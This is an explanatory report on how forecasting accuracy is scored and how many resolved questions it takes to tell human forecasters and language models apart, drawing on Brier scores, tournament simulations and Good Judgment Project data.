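# Measuring Forecasting Ability on AI Developments in People and Language Models

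## How forecasts are scored and what a reliable measure would be

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing the evidence rather than running a statistical model. Volunteers do it on public websites such as Metaculus, and traders do it with money on prediction markets such as Polymarket. From 2011, several thousand people did it for the Good Judgment Project, an academic team in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The project called its most accurate participants, roughly the top 2% each season, superforecasters. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now produce forecasts too, and researchers score these alongside people's forecasts.

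Some of these forecasts are about AI itself, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by a certain date. Past scores are a natural guide to whose forecasts about AI deserve weight, but how informative they are depends on how the scoring works.

### Questions, outcomes and the Brier score

A forecasting question is a question about a future event with written criteria for settling the answer. From May 2023, for example, users of the market site Manifold bet on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Resolving a question means settling it once the outcome is known, and the horizon is the time between a forecast and the question's resolution. Resolutions can be mistaken or disputed. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point to cases of both on Polymarket, and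 to an error rate of 1 to 5% when an AI search tool resolved questions.

If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it does not happen, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, because it allowed a 20% chance of that outcome. As Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017) write in *An IRT forecasting model*, "the outcome cannot falsify the forecast". Someone who said 60% would score better on this question but could still be the worse forecaster. Only scoring both over many questions can show which is better.

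The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, which *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Glenn Brier, 1950) proposed for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

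The appeal of the Brier score is that honesty pays. Let q be the probability a forecaster really believes and p the one she states. She expects to score (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster has no control over the second term, and the first is smallest, at zero, when p = q. If she believes 80% and reports 80%, her expected score is 0.16. If she reports 90% instead, it rises to 0.17, and at 100% it rises to 0.20. A score is called a proper scoring rule if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

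Some plausible-looking scoring rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards the probability placed on the actual outcome, with higher scores being better. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, a forecaster who honestly says 17% averages 0.72 under this rule, while one who says 5% averages 0.80. Metaculus itself uses the logarithm of that probability, which is proper and much harsher on confident mistakes. A forecaster who is wrong loses 4.6 points at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%.

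Part of a forecaster's score is outside their control. MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that when an event's true probability is 50%, q(1 − q) is 0.25, and a forecaster who is off by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to that on average. This is why telling two forecasters apart takes so many questions.

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities when forecasters want the best average score, but a prize for first place gives them reason to misreport. MacKay was leading his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup contest with a few games to go, and he protected his lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. Players who trail have the opposite incentive and gamble on extreme answers. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning. The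 top forecaster on a leaderboard may therefore have gambled and got lucky.

Two scoring conventions can confuse readers who compare studies. Brier's original version sums the squared errors for "happens" and "does not happen", so it runs from 0 to 2, and a 50% forecast scores 0.5. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) uses that scale, as does much of the work on the Good Judgment Project; halving the scores converts them to the 0-to-1 scale. The other convention concerns forecasts that people revise. According to *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018), the IARPA tournament scored each competitor's current forecast every day, averaged the daily scores within each question, and then averaged across questions, so a question open for months counted no more than one open for a week.

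Averaging scores over time needs a further correction for questions that ask "will this happen by a given date", which are common for AI. These questions can resolve early only as yes, so a forecaster could start near 100%, lower the forecast over time, and earn good scores if the event came early. To prevent this, Metaculus gives a score of zero for each day between an early resolution and the planned closing date.

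### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is one of two abilities that affect a Brier score. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as her stated probabilities imply. For example, if it rains on three of the ten days for which she said 30%, she is calibrated at 30%. Brier tabulated 85 real rain forecasts that were poorly calibrated. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time.

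Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a papal conclave of 100 cardinals and 100 questions, one on whether each cardinal will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. One in a hundred is elected, so her calibration is perfect, but her forecast is useless. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. He discriminates better, but his calibration is worse because one in five of his 10% forecasts came true.

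The Brier score still prefers him, at 0.0085 against 0.0099. Merkle and Hartman set out the standard way to see why, a decomposition due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination.

The uncertainty term depends only on how often the events happen, so it is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for both forecasters. For the one who said 1% throughout, the miscalibration and discrimination terms are both zero. For the other, miscalibration adds 0.0005 to the score and discrimination subtracts 0.0019. An evaluation that reported calibration alone would favor the first forecaster, even though the second has the better overall score.

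### Why raw scores do not compare across question sets

The uncertainty term depends only on the questions, and it varies widely. Someone who always forecasts the base rate will average a Brier score of 0.25 on events that happen half the time and 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster skilled enough to average 0.15 on the first kind of question would still have a score about three times as high, and therefore worse, than someone who forecasts only the base rate on the second kind.

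Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, ran seven language models on 40 resolved Manifold questions and measured how much of the variation in Brier scores came from the questions and how much from the models. Differences between questions accounted for about 85% of the variation, and differences between models for 0.5%. They note that seven models are too few to estimate the models' share precisely, and it was 3.2% and 7.5% in two other sets of questions. In all three sets, the questions accounted for much more of the variation than the models did.

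Scores are even harder to compare when forecasters choose which questions to answer. Bo and colleagues note that forecasters tend to choose subjects they know or events that look easy, which makes their average scores look better. Comparing forecasters only on questions they all answered works unless they specialise. A stock analyst who covers car makers and one who covers telecoms may have no questions in common, and the gap between their scores may only reflect which industry is easier to predict.

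One remedy is to score each forecaster against the others on the same question. Metaculus's peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, times 100. If three people give an event 80%, 60% and 50%, and it happens, their peer scores are about +38, −5 and −33. The peer scores on any question sum to zero. Other measures compare Brier scores. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of the crowd's median forecast, and *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) proposes an "Alpha Score" that compares AI agents with a prediction market's price. A hard question worsens the scores on both sides of the comparison, so much of the effect of its difficulty cancels out.

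The remaining score measures a forecaster's standing relative to the others, so +10 among novices is a different achievement from +10 among superforecasters. The Alignment Forum's page on *Scoring Rules* notes that scoring against a crowd also encourages people to answer only the questions where they think they know more than the crowd.

The other remedy, difficulty adjustment, estimates how hard each question was and corrects for it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula used by ForecastBench, a benchmark that ranks language models. The formula subtracts the question's estimated difficulty from the raw Brier score and adds back the average difficulty of all questions. If the average is 0.15, a raw score of 0.20 on a question of difficulty 0.25 becomes 0.10, and a raw score of 0.08 on a question of difficulty 0.02 becomes 0.21. Lower scores are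 better, so the adjustment reverses the order of these two forecasts. ForecastBench has since put the adjusted score on its own scale.

ForecastBench estimates a question's difficulty from the market's own Brier score where a market exists, and otherwise from a statistical model that fits an effect for each question and each forecaster at once (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). Bo and colleagues use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates skill and difficulty together and also gives more weight to questions that separate strong forecasters from weak ones. On Good Judgment Project data, their skill estimates from three years predicted people's Brier scores in the fourth better than raw average scores did, which is decent evidence that the correction removes noise.

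MacKay is not persuaded by any kind of rescaling and concludes that "there is no fair way to compare scores in different tournaments". His argument is against dividing by a baseline, which also stretches the differences due to skill. Subtracting an estimated difficulty avoids this objection, but it requires some forecasters to have answered questions from both sets, or a chain of forecasters to link them. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, shared no questions with the superforecasters they compared it with, so the comparison relied entirely on other models to link them. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) makes the same point, though the company, which grew out of the Good Judgment Project, has an interest in the result.

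Item response theory also assumes that all the questions draw on the same underlying ability, and its skill estimates are comparable only if they do. If forecasting elections and forecasting AI progress are partly different skills, adjusting for question difficulty will not turn a measure of one into a measure of the other.

### Repeatability, lasting skill and transfer

To ask whether a score identifies good forecasters of AI is really to ask three things, and each needs its own evidence.

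The narrowest test of a reliable measure is whether its scores are repeatable. Researchers can check this by randomly splitting a set of questions in half and scoring every forecaster on each half. If the same forecasters don't rank highest on both halves, the ranking is mostly luck.

Agreement between the halves can still mislead, because the outcomes being forecast can share causes. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering a batch of questions about American policy in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain, and happens to be right, will do well on both halves because of one lucky guess.

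Showing that a score reflects a lasting trait requires new questions from a new period. Atanasov and Himmelstein define skill as consistently strong performance relative to others across many questions. Score reliability is the share of the differences between forecasters' scores that reflects lasting differences in skill, and it runs from 0 (all luck) to 1 (all skill). Lasting skill is harder to define for language models, because a fixed model keeps its abilities while its knowledge goes out of date, and its developer has often replaced it by the time a long-running question resolves.

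Transfer is the extent to which skill on one kind of question carries over to another, in this case to questions about AI developments. Paleka and colleagues see little evidence that success on current forecasting benchmarks generalises, and the mix of questions is a reason not to assume that it does. Of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions they tabulate, 3,220 came from a database of armed conflict and protest, and 259 concerned science and technology of any kind.

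How much of this a user needs depends on the use. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, invite developers to submit their systems for scoring, and a developer who only wants to know whether a new version beats the old one on similar questions needs only a repeatable score. A government office that wants to weight some members of an expert panel on AI more heavily than others needs transfer as well, often over long horizons. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term dangers, including AI. By mid-2025, 38 near-term questions had resolved and could be used to score them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Anyone who weights the panel's long-range AI forecasts by those scores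 assumes that accuracy over three years, on a mixture of subjects, carries over to forecasts about AI decades ahead.

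## How many resolved questions it takes to tell forecasters apart

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 38 resolved questions for scoring 169 people. Whether that is enough to tell them apart depends on how large the differences in skill are compared with the luck in each score.

### Two forecasters on the same questions

Suppose an event has a true probability p, and a forecaster's stated probability is off by d. By the same algebra that shows the Brier score to be proper, her expected score is

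p(1 − p) + d².

Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls the first term "irreducible randomness". Only the second reflects skill, and squaring makes it small: halving an error from ten points to five cuts its cost from 0.01 to 0.0025. On a set of questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 95%, a forecaster who knew every true probability would average 0.1675, and one who was off by ten points each time would average 0.1775. (Nobody can observe a true probability, and Aldous sets aside the philosophical question of what one is. The calculations below need only the assumption that there is one.)

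The least noisy way to compare two forecasters is to give them the same questions, because then the same lucky and unlucky outcomes affect both. Let one forecaster state the true probability p and the other state p + d, and let X be the outcome, 1 or 0. The second forecaster's score minus the first's is

(p + d − X)² − (p − X)² = d² + 2d(p − X).

X equals p on average, so the last term averages zero and the mean gap is d². The variance of X is p(1 − p), so the variance of the gap is 4d²p(1 − p). Over n independent questions, the average gap has a standard error of 2d√(p(1 − p)/n).

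The usual statistical standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a test that wrongly finds a difference between equals 5% of the time. To meet it, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the two-sided 5% test plus 0.84 for the 80%). Setting d² equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 7.84 × 4p(1 − p) / d².

If every event has a 50% chance and the second forecaster is always off by ten percentage points, it takes 784 questions to tell the two apart. If every event has a 90% chance, it takes about 282, because nearly certain outcomes add less noise. If the error is five points and every event has a 50% chance, it takes 3,136.

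Making a decent guess about which forecaster is better takes far fewer questions. After 100 coin-flip questions, the gap of 0.01 is one standard error, so the better forecaster is ahead about 84% of the time. After 271 questions, she is ahead 95% of the time. Someone who has to choose between two advisers, and loses little by choosing wrongly, can reasonably go with whoever is ahead.

A simulation by Metaculus staff gives similar results with a log score. It drew true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1 and compared a perfect forecaster with others whose forecasts had random errors. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one in 24% of tournaments with 50 questions. At 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time.

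The simulation's author argued that a consistent error of ten points matters even if 100 questions cannot separate two forecasters, in reply to a reader who had doubted this. How much it matters depends on where the error falls. Saying 60% instead of 50% will change few decisions, but saying 15% instead of 5% triples the apparent risk. The second kind of error is also easier to detect, since the formula gives only about 150 questions when p is 5%.

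In practice neither forecaster knows the true probability. If they are off by a and b, the mean gap is a² − b², and the noise depends on a − b, which is how far apart their forecasts are. The required number of questions becomes

n = 7.84 × 4p(1 − p) / (a + b)²,

where errors in opposite directions have opposite signs. Suppose the events are coin flips and one forecaster is off by ten points and the other by four. If both are too high, it takes 400 questions to tell them apart. If one is too high and the other too low, it takes about 2,180. The gap between their expected scores is 0.0084 in both cases, but forecasters who err in the same direction make similar forecasts, so the luck of the outcomes affects them similarly and more of it cancels.

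### Measuring an edge over a market

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov did a similar calculation for AI agents that forecast Polymarket questions, using the market price as the second forecaster. They measure an agent's edge by its Alpha Score, which is the market's Brier score minus the agent's Brier score. They assume events with a 50% chance of happening, an agent whose forecast differs from the market price by 0.15 on every question, and a one-sided 5% test of whether the agent is better than the market. Under these assumptions, the required number of questions is 0.139 divided by the square of the edge.

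| True edge over the market (Brier score) | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.03 | 155 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

A two-sided test would need about 27% more questions, or 441 for an edge of 0.02.

Here, halving the edge quadruples the number of questions needed, whereas halving the gap in scores only doubled it in the earlier comparison with a perfect forecaster. The results differ because Nechepurenko and Shuvalov hold the disagreement between the agent and the market fixed. If the two always differ by 0.15, the noise in the comparison stays the same however small the edge becomes. In the earlier comparison, a forecaster who got closer to the true probability also got closer to the perfect forecaster's forecasts, so the noise shrank along with the gap.

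Fixed disagreement is the more realistic assumption for two forecasters who reason separately, because they can be about equally accurate and still disagree. It also limits the plausible size of an edge. If the market were off by 0.15 and the agent knew the true probabilities exactly, its edge would be 0.15² = 0.0225. An edge of 0.02 is therefore close to what a perfect forecaster would have over a rather poor market.

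Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested their method on simulated agents over 50 rounds of seven questions each. These 350 questions were easily enough to show that an agent guessing at random was worse than the market. Three other agents finished ahead of the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of these leads was statistically significant. By the formula, it takes 2,200 questions to detect an edge of 0.008 and 15,500 to detect one of 0.003. They conclude that any ranking of leading language models from a short test against prediction markets should be provisional. Because they chose the agents' skill themselves, the simulation does not show how far apart real models are, but the conclusion holds for any models whose differences are that small.

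They also suggest scoring an agent only on questions where it clearly disagrees with the market. If the agent copies the market price, both get the same score whatever happens, so the question adds neither signal nor noise to the comparison. Dropping such questions would show how much evidence there is, but it would not make the comparison more precise. If an agent copies the market on 300 questions and disagrees on 50, only those 50 are evidence of how it compares with the market.

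Real tests are often smaller than these calculations require. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* compares forecasting systems on sets of 200 ForecastBench questions. Only about 300 of the roughly 500 questions that ForecastBench asks on each date had resolved by April 2026. Under Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's assumptions, a system would need an edge of about 0.026 for a 200-question test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. All of these figures also assume that the questions are independent, but several questions about the same election are not.

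### Why the winner of a large tournament may not be among the best

Ranking hundreds of contestants in a tournament is harder than comparing two. Aldous simulated such a tournament with 100 questions, which he says is roughly the number in the real tournaments he knows of. The true probabilities were 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, with ten questions at each level. Each contestant had a fixed error size, so a contestant with an error of ten points stated a probability ten points too high or too low, at random, on every question.

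In comparisons between two contestants, the one whose errors were five points smaller (10 against 15, for example, or 20 against 25) got the better score about three times in four. When the errors were ten points smaller, this rose to about nine times in ten.

Aldous then entered 300 contestants, with errors spaced evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner most likely ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

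He explains that the best contestants all state nearly the true probabilities, so their forecasts and scores are nearly the same. Contestants who are off by about ten points have worse scores on average, but their forecasts differ from one another. With 100 or so such people, a few will happen to have erred mostly in the direction of what occurred. Aldous compares the contestants to people shooting at a red target when the score depends on the distance to an invisible blue target nearby. The best shots all land near the red target and score about the same, while some of the worse shots land near the blue one by luck.

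He gives a version that is easy to check by hand. If all 100 events are coin flips, a perfect forecaster's squared errors add up to exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random on each question will total 26 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1, and has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Someone who says 30% or 70% at random will total 29 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Among 300 such forecasters, a few will land about three standard deviations below their average, so the winning total will be around 23, which is lower than the perfect forecaster's 25.

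A forecasting error can improve a score by luck, whereas a mistake in a sports tournament nearly always hurts the player's result. If an event has a 50% chance of happening, a forecast of 60% scores better than a forecast of 50% about half the time, and its average score is only slightly worse.

The paradox is strongest when some contestants are nearly perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's errors, so that even the best were off by 5, 10 or 15 points, the more accurate contestants were again more likely to win. Even then, both the winners and the top ten finishers were less concentrated among the very best than one might expect, so looking at a short list of leaders instead of a single winner does not solve the problem.

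Aldous's model assumes that contestants have no general tendency to forecast too high or too low and that their errors are independent. He doubts that either assumption is realistic, and he considers the second the more serious problem because people who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction.

If all contestants overestimate probabilities and differ only in how much, the most accurate one has a comparatively good chance of winning, because she wins whenever fewer events happen than expected. The weaker contestants' errors all go in the same direction, so one of them is less likely to be close to the outcomes by luck. But if unusually many events happen, those who overestimated most will do well. Aldous also tried a field in which half the contestants overestimated and half underestimated. A nearly top-rated contestant was then likely to win when the outcomes were balanced,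 but biased contestants won some of the tournaments when the outcomes were unbalanced.

The simulation is therefore a reason not to read much into first place, but it is not an estimate of how often real winners are mediocre. Aldous notes that the Good Judgment Project promoted its top scorers each year on the assumption that a high score was strong evidence of ability, an assumption he thinks "deserves some scrutiny". The superforecasters' later results test that assumption better than any model of a single tournament.

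### The reliability of a whole ranking

A user who wants to weight a panel of forecasters needs the whole ranking, and score reliability measures how far to trust it. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, start from classical test theory, in which an observed score is the sum of a person's true skill and random error. They compare it to a basketball game between two players, who would almost certainly get a different score if they played again, even though neither player's skill had changed.

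Let s be the standard deviation of true skill across forecasters, measured in Brier points, and let e be the standard deviation of the noise in a score on one question. Averaging over n independent questions reduces the variance of the noise to e²/n. The formula for score reliability is then

reliability = s² / (s² + e²/n).

Reliability reaches one half when n equals (e/s)². The table gives values for two illustrative cases.

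| Resolved questions | s = 0.02, e = 0.2 | s = 0.04, e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 38 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Reliability is also the expected correlation between the same people's scores on two separate sets of n questions. It also determines how far to shrink a good score toward the average. If the reliability is 0.5 and someone's score is 0.04 better than the average, the best estimate is that she is really about 0.02 better.

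An e of 0.2 is plausible but probably a little high. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), three language models had average Brier scores of about 0.22, with standard deviations between 0.15 and 0.17. With e = 0.16 and s = 0.02, reliability at 100 questions would be 0.61 instead of 0.50.

Those standard deviations include differences in difficulty between questions, much of which cancels when everyone answers the same ones. If a forecaster's probabilities are typically ten percentage points away from the rest of the group's on coin-flip events, the noise relative to the group is 0.1 per question. That halves the ratio of noise to skill, so the right-hand column applies even with s = 0.02. A panel whose members all answer the same 100 questions can therefore be as informative as one whose members each answer 400 different ones.

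In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues studied 241 of the Good Judgment Project's most active volunteers. Taking a tenth of these people at a time, they compared each person's average Brier score on ten randomly chosen forecasts with the same person's average on 66 others, and found a correlation of 0.48. By the formula, this implies that e was a little under five times s, which is close to the right-hand column.

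The group included many superforecasters along with ordinary volunteers, so its members differed widely in skill. Reliability depends on the group as well as the test. If s is only 0.01, as it might be among people already selected for accuracy in a tournament, 100 questions with e = 0.2 give a reliability of 0.2. The same 100 questions could be enough to rank a mixed group fairly well but almost useless for identifying the best superforecasters.

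### The cost of many comparisons

Picking the top scorer also selects for luck. Suppose 100 forecasters have identical skill and each answers 100 questions, with e = 0.2. The standard error of each score is 0.02, and if the errors are independent, the luckiest forecaster will on average score about 0.05 better than the group, which is more than most of the real differences discussed above.

Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. A test that wrongly finds a difference between equally skilled forecasters 5% of the time will find at least one difference about 64% of the time across 20 independent pairs. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the first example above would need about 1,490 questions instead of 784. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* uses a milder correction when comparing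 prompts. Before correction, seven prompts differed from the control prompt at the 5% level.

Fortunately, the number of questions does not have to grow in proportion to the number of forecasters. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, prove that if everyone reports honestly, picking the top scorer among N forecasters will, with probability 1 − δ, find someone within ε of the best after at most

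2 ln(N/δ) / ε²

questions. Here ε is a difference in expected Brier score. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,060 questions for ten forecasters and about 1,980 for a thousand. They also show that no method can do much better than this in the worst case.

The number of questions needed depends much more on the accuracy requirement than on the number of contestants. An ε of 0.1 is a very loose standard, equal to the gap in score between a perfect forecaster and one who is always off by 32 percentage points. Tightening it to 0.01 multiplies the number of questions by 100. Real tournaments should need fewer questions than these guarantees require, because the proof allows for forecasters who disagree wildly on every question.

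The guarantee also depends on forecasters reporting honestly, and picking the top scorer discourages this. In an example by Frongillo and colleagues, an event has a 50% chance, Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Alice is the best forecaster, but she cannot win, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it does not. If she says 0% or 100% instead, her chance of winning rises to 50%.

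An earlier method removed this incentive by holding a lottery on each question, giving better odds to forecasters with better scores, and choosing whoever won the most lotteries. Honest reporting is the best strategy under these rules, but the lotteries add so much noise that the number of questions needed grows faster than the number of forecasters. Frongillo and colleagues propose a selection rule from machine learning that reacts less sharply to small changes in the scores. Under their rule, forecasters never gain by reporting a probability far from their real belief, and the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, as it would if everyone reported honestly.

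### What item response models add

Average scores count every question equally, whereas item response models give more weight to questions that separate strong forecasters from weak ones. Psychometricians call this property the question's discrimination, but this report uses the term "separating power" to avoid confusion with a forecaster's discrimination.

In the model of Bo and colleagues, a forecaster with skill θ gets a Brier score of s on a question with a probability proportional to

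exp[a(1 − s)(θ − b − ρ)],

where a is the question's separating power, b is its difficulty and ρ is a constant for each possible score. When a is large, a small increase in skill makes a good score much more likely. When a is near zero, strong and weak forecasters do about equally well. It follows from the model that the best summary of a person's record is a sum of Brier scores in which each question's weight is its separating power.

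The weights were very uneven. Across 157 Good Judgment Project questions, the estimates of a ranged from 0.04 to 10.43. The model fitted 22 questions poorly, and these had low separating power. They included 13 of the 32 questions on which the status quo changed, but only 7 of the 120 on which it held.

Giving surprises less weight is reasonable, since an event that nearly everyone got wrong is weak evidence of who forecasts better. But it also gives less credit to anyone who foresaw a surprise for good reasons, which is a drawback for a user who wants to find people who can anticipate abrupt changes.

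Merkle and colleagues built the earlier of the two models, which also accounts for the date of each forecast. Questions get easier as their closing dates approach, so someone who forecasts early will look worse than someone equally good who waits. They tested the model by deleting 30% of the forecasts and predicting them from the rest. The model explained about 43% of the variation in the deleted forecasts. A model based only on the question explained 15%, and one based only on the forecaster explained 5%.

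This kind of model appears to help most when there is little data. In the test with ten forecasts per person, the correlation between early and later results was 0.48 for average Brier scores, 0.59 for scores compared with the crowd's on the same question, and 0.73 for the model's estimates of skill. The model gave the highest correlation in all 20 repetitions of the test.

That is stronger evidence of consistency than of accuracy, because Merkle and colleagues compared their model's early estimates with its later ones. The model is not a proper scoring rule. People who make extreme forecasts and are usually right get high estimates, and being badly wrong lowers those estimates only slightly. A tendency to make extreme forecasts may well be stable, and if so it would raise the correlation whether or not it improved anyone's forecasts.

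Bo and colleagues' fourth-year predictions were a more demanding test. Among 130 people, their model's estimates explained 39% of the variation in fourth-year Brier scores, compared with 37% for plain Brier scores and 7% for estimates from the model of Merkle and colleagues. The improvement over plain Brier scores was small because these people had each answered well over 100 questions, so simple averages had already removed most of the noise that a better model could remove.

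Bo and colleagues also tested their method on incomplete data. They simulated 300 forecasters and deleted 80% of the answers, which left about 30 questions per forecaster. The correlation between estimated and true skill was still between 0.85 and 0.88, compared with 0.97 for complete data. However, the simulated answers came from the method's own model, so real forecasters may be harder to measure.

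Estimates of skill can also reflect traits other than judgment. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* applied item response models to two years of data from the Good Judgment Project and found that traits associated with strategic responding could distinguish superforecasters from others. It concludes that it is difficult to say which traits explain the superforecasters' better results.

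Another limit is that forecasting questions can't be reused the way exam questions can because, as Merkle and colleagues point out, they are useless once people know the answer. An examiner can try out questions on one group of students and keep those with high separating power for later groups. The weights for forecasting questions come from questions that have already resolved and that many people answered, so a new subject with few resolved questions provides little data for estimating them.

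## Whether forecasting skill persists in people

Aldous's paradox is a reason to doubt that the winner of a single tournament is among its best forecasters, but his contestants were simulated. With real people, the test is whether those who score well in one season also score well on new questions in the next. The Good Judgment Project provides the main evidence on this because it scored many of the same people year after year.

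### Recruits, questions and the top 2%

IARPA had five university-based research groups compete on the same questions to find the best way of getting accurate probabilities from a crowd. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the groups, the Good Judgment Project. The tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 and drew more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions, according to Schoemaker and Tetlock's *Superforecasting* (2016). IARPA stopped funding the other groups after the second season, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

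The project's win is weak evidence of individual skill. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues attribute roughly 10% of the project's advantage to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, about 10% each to training and teamwork, and 35% to better statistical methods of combining forecasts.

Evidence about individuals comes mostly from the first two seasons, which ran from September 2011 to April 2012 and from June 2012 to April 2013. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe recruiting volunteers through professional societies, research centers, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests. Almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, and 83% were men. Anyone who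 answered at least 25 questions in a season was paid $150 in the first season or $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy. Leaderboards displayed the best scores.

IARPA chose the questions. In the first two seasons, 199 questions closed after being open for an average of 102 days. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012, and another was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January 9 and April 1, 2012. People could revise a forecast as often as they liked.

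In the first season the researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the crowd's forecasts, to join a team, or to trade on a prediction market. They also randomly assigned people to training in probabilistic reasoning, training in imagining scenarios, or no training, which made 12 groups. For the second season, they put the five best scorers from each group, 60 people in all, in five elite teams of 12. These were the first superforecasters, and the project picked a new top 2% every year.

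Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) cautions that the top 2% is a chosen cutoff, not a natural break in ability. The people who just missed it were almost as good as those who just made it, and this similarity later proved useful for research.

### What the top scorers did next

Regression to the mean occurs when people selected for an extreme score tend to score closer to average the next time, because some of them were lucky the first time and may not be lucky again. Tetlock and colleagues informally asked experts what would happen to the elite teams. One predicted that the "lucky 'supers'" would soon regress, and another that the elite title would make them conceited. Others expected them to do well, either because past performance and intelligence predict future performance or because the title would become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

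The superforecasters did very well. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues report average Brier scores for different periods in a question's life, shown below on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Second-season group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Regular teams, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

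Superforecasters did about as well in a question's first week as untrained people working alone did in its last week. These are raw scores, and people chose their own questions, but superforecasters still led by a wide margin after the researchers adjusted for question difficulty. They also had better calibration and discrimination than people on trained regular teams.

The researchers found no evidence of regression to the mean in the second season. A later paper by the project, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, reports that the superforecasters did not regress to the mean two years in a row.

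AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives two other widely quoted figures: a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' performance in one year and the next, and roughly 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from year to year. In an accompanying blog post, AI Impacts acknowledges "some regression to the mean". This is consistent with the project's account, because a group's average can hold steady while some of its members drop out of the top.

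If only skill and luck matter, a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 is too low to explain why 70% of superforecasters kept the title. If scores in both years follow a bell curve with that correlation, only about 27% of one year's top 2% would finish in the top 2% again. Reaching 70% would take a correlation of about 0.95. Either something else helped the superforecasters stay on top, or they could keep the title without finishing in the top 2% again.

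The 0.65 figure is the better guide to how much skill lasts in an ordinary forecaster. It is close to what Bo and colleagues found over a longer gap, where earlier Brier scores explained 37% of the variation in fourth-year scores, equivalent to a correlation of 0.61.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found a similar pattern among forecasters who were not superforecasters. It studied 743 people who took part in both seasons and made at least 30 predictions. Including superforecasters did not change the results. After 25 questions had closed, and people had tried about 15 each, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst scorers and followed both groups over the remaining 174 questions.

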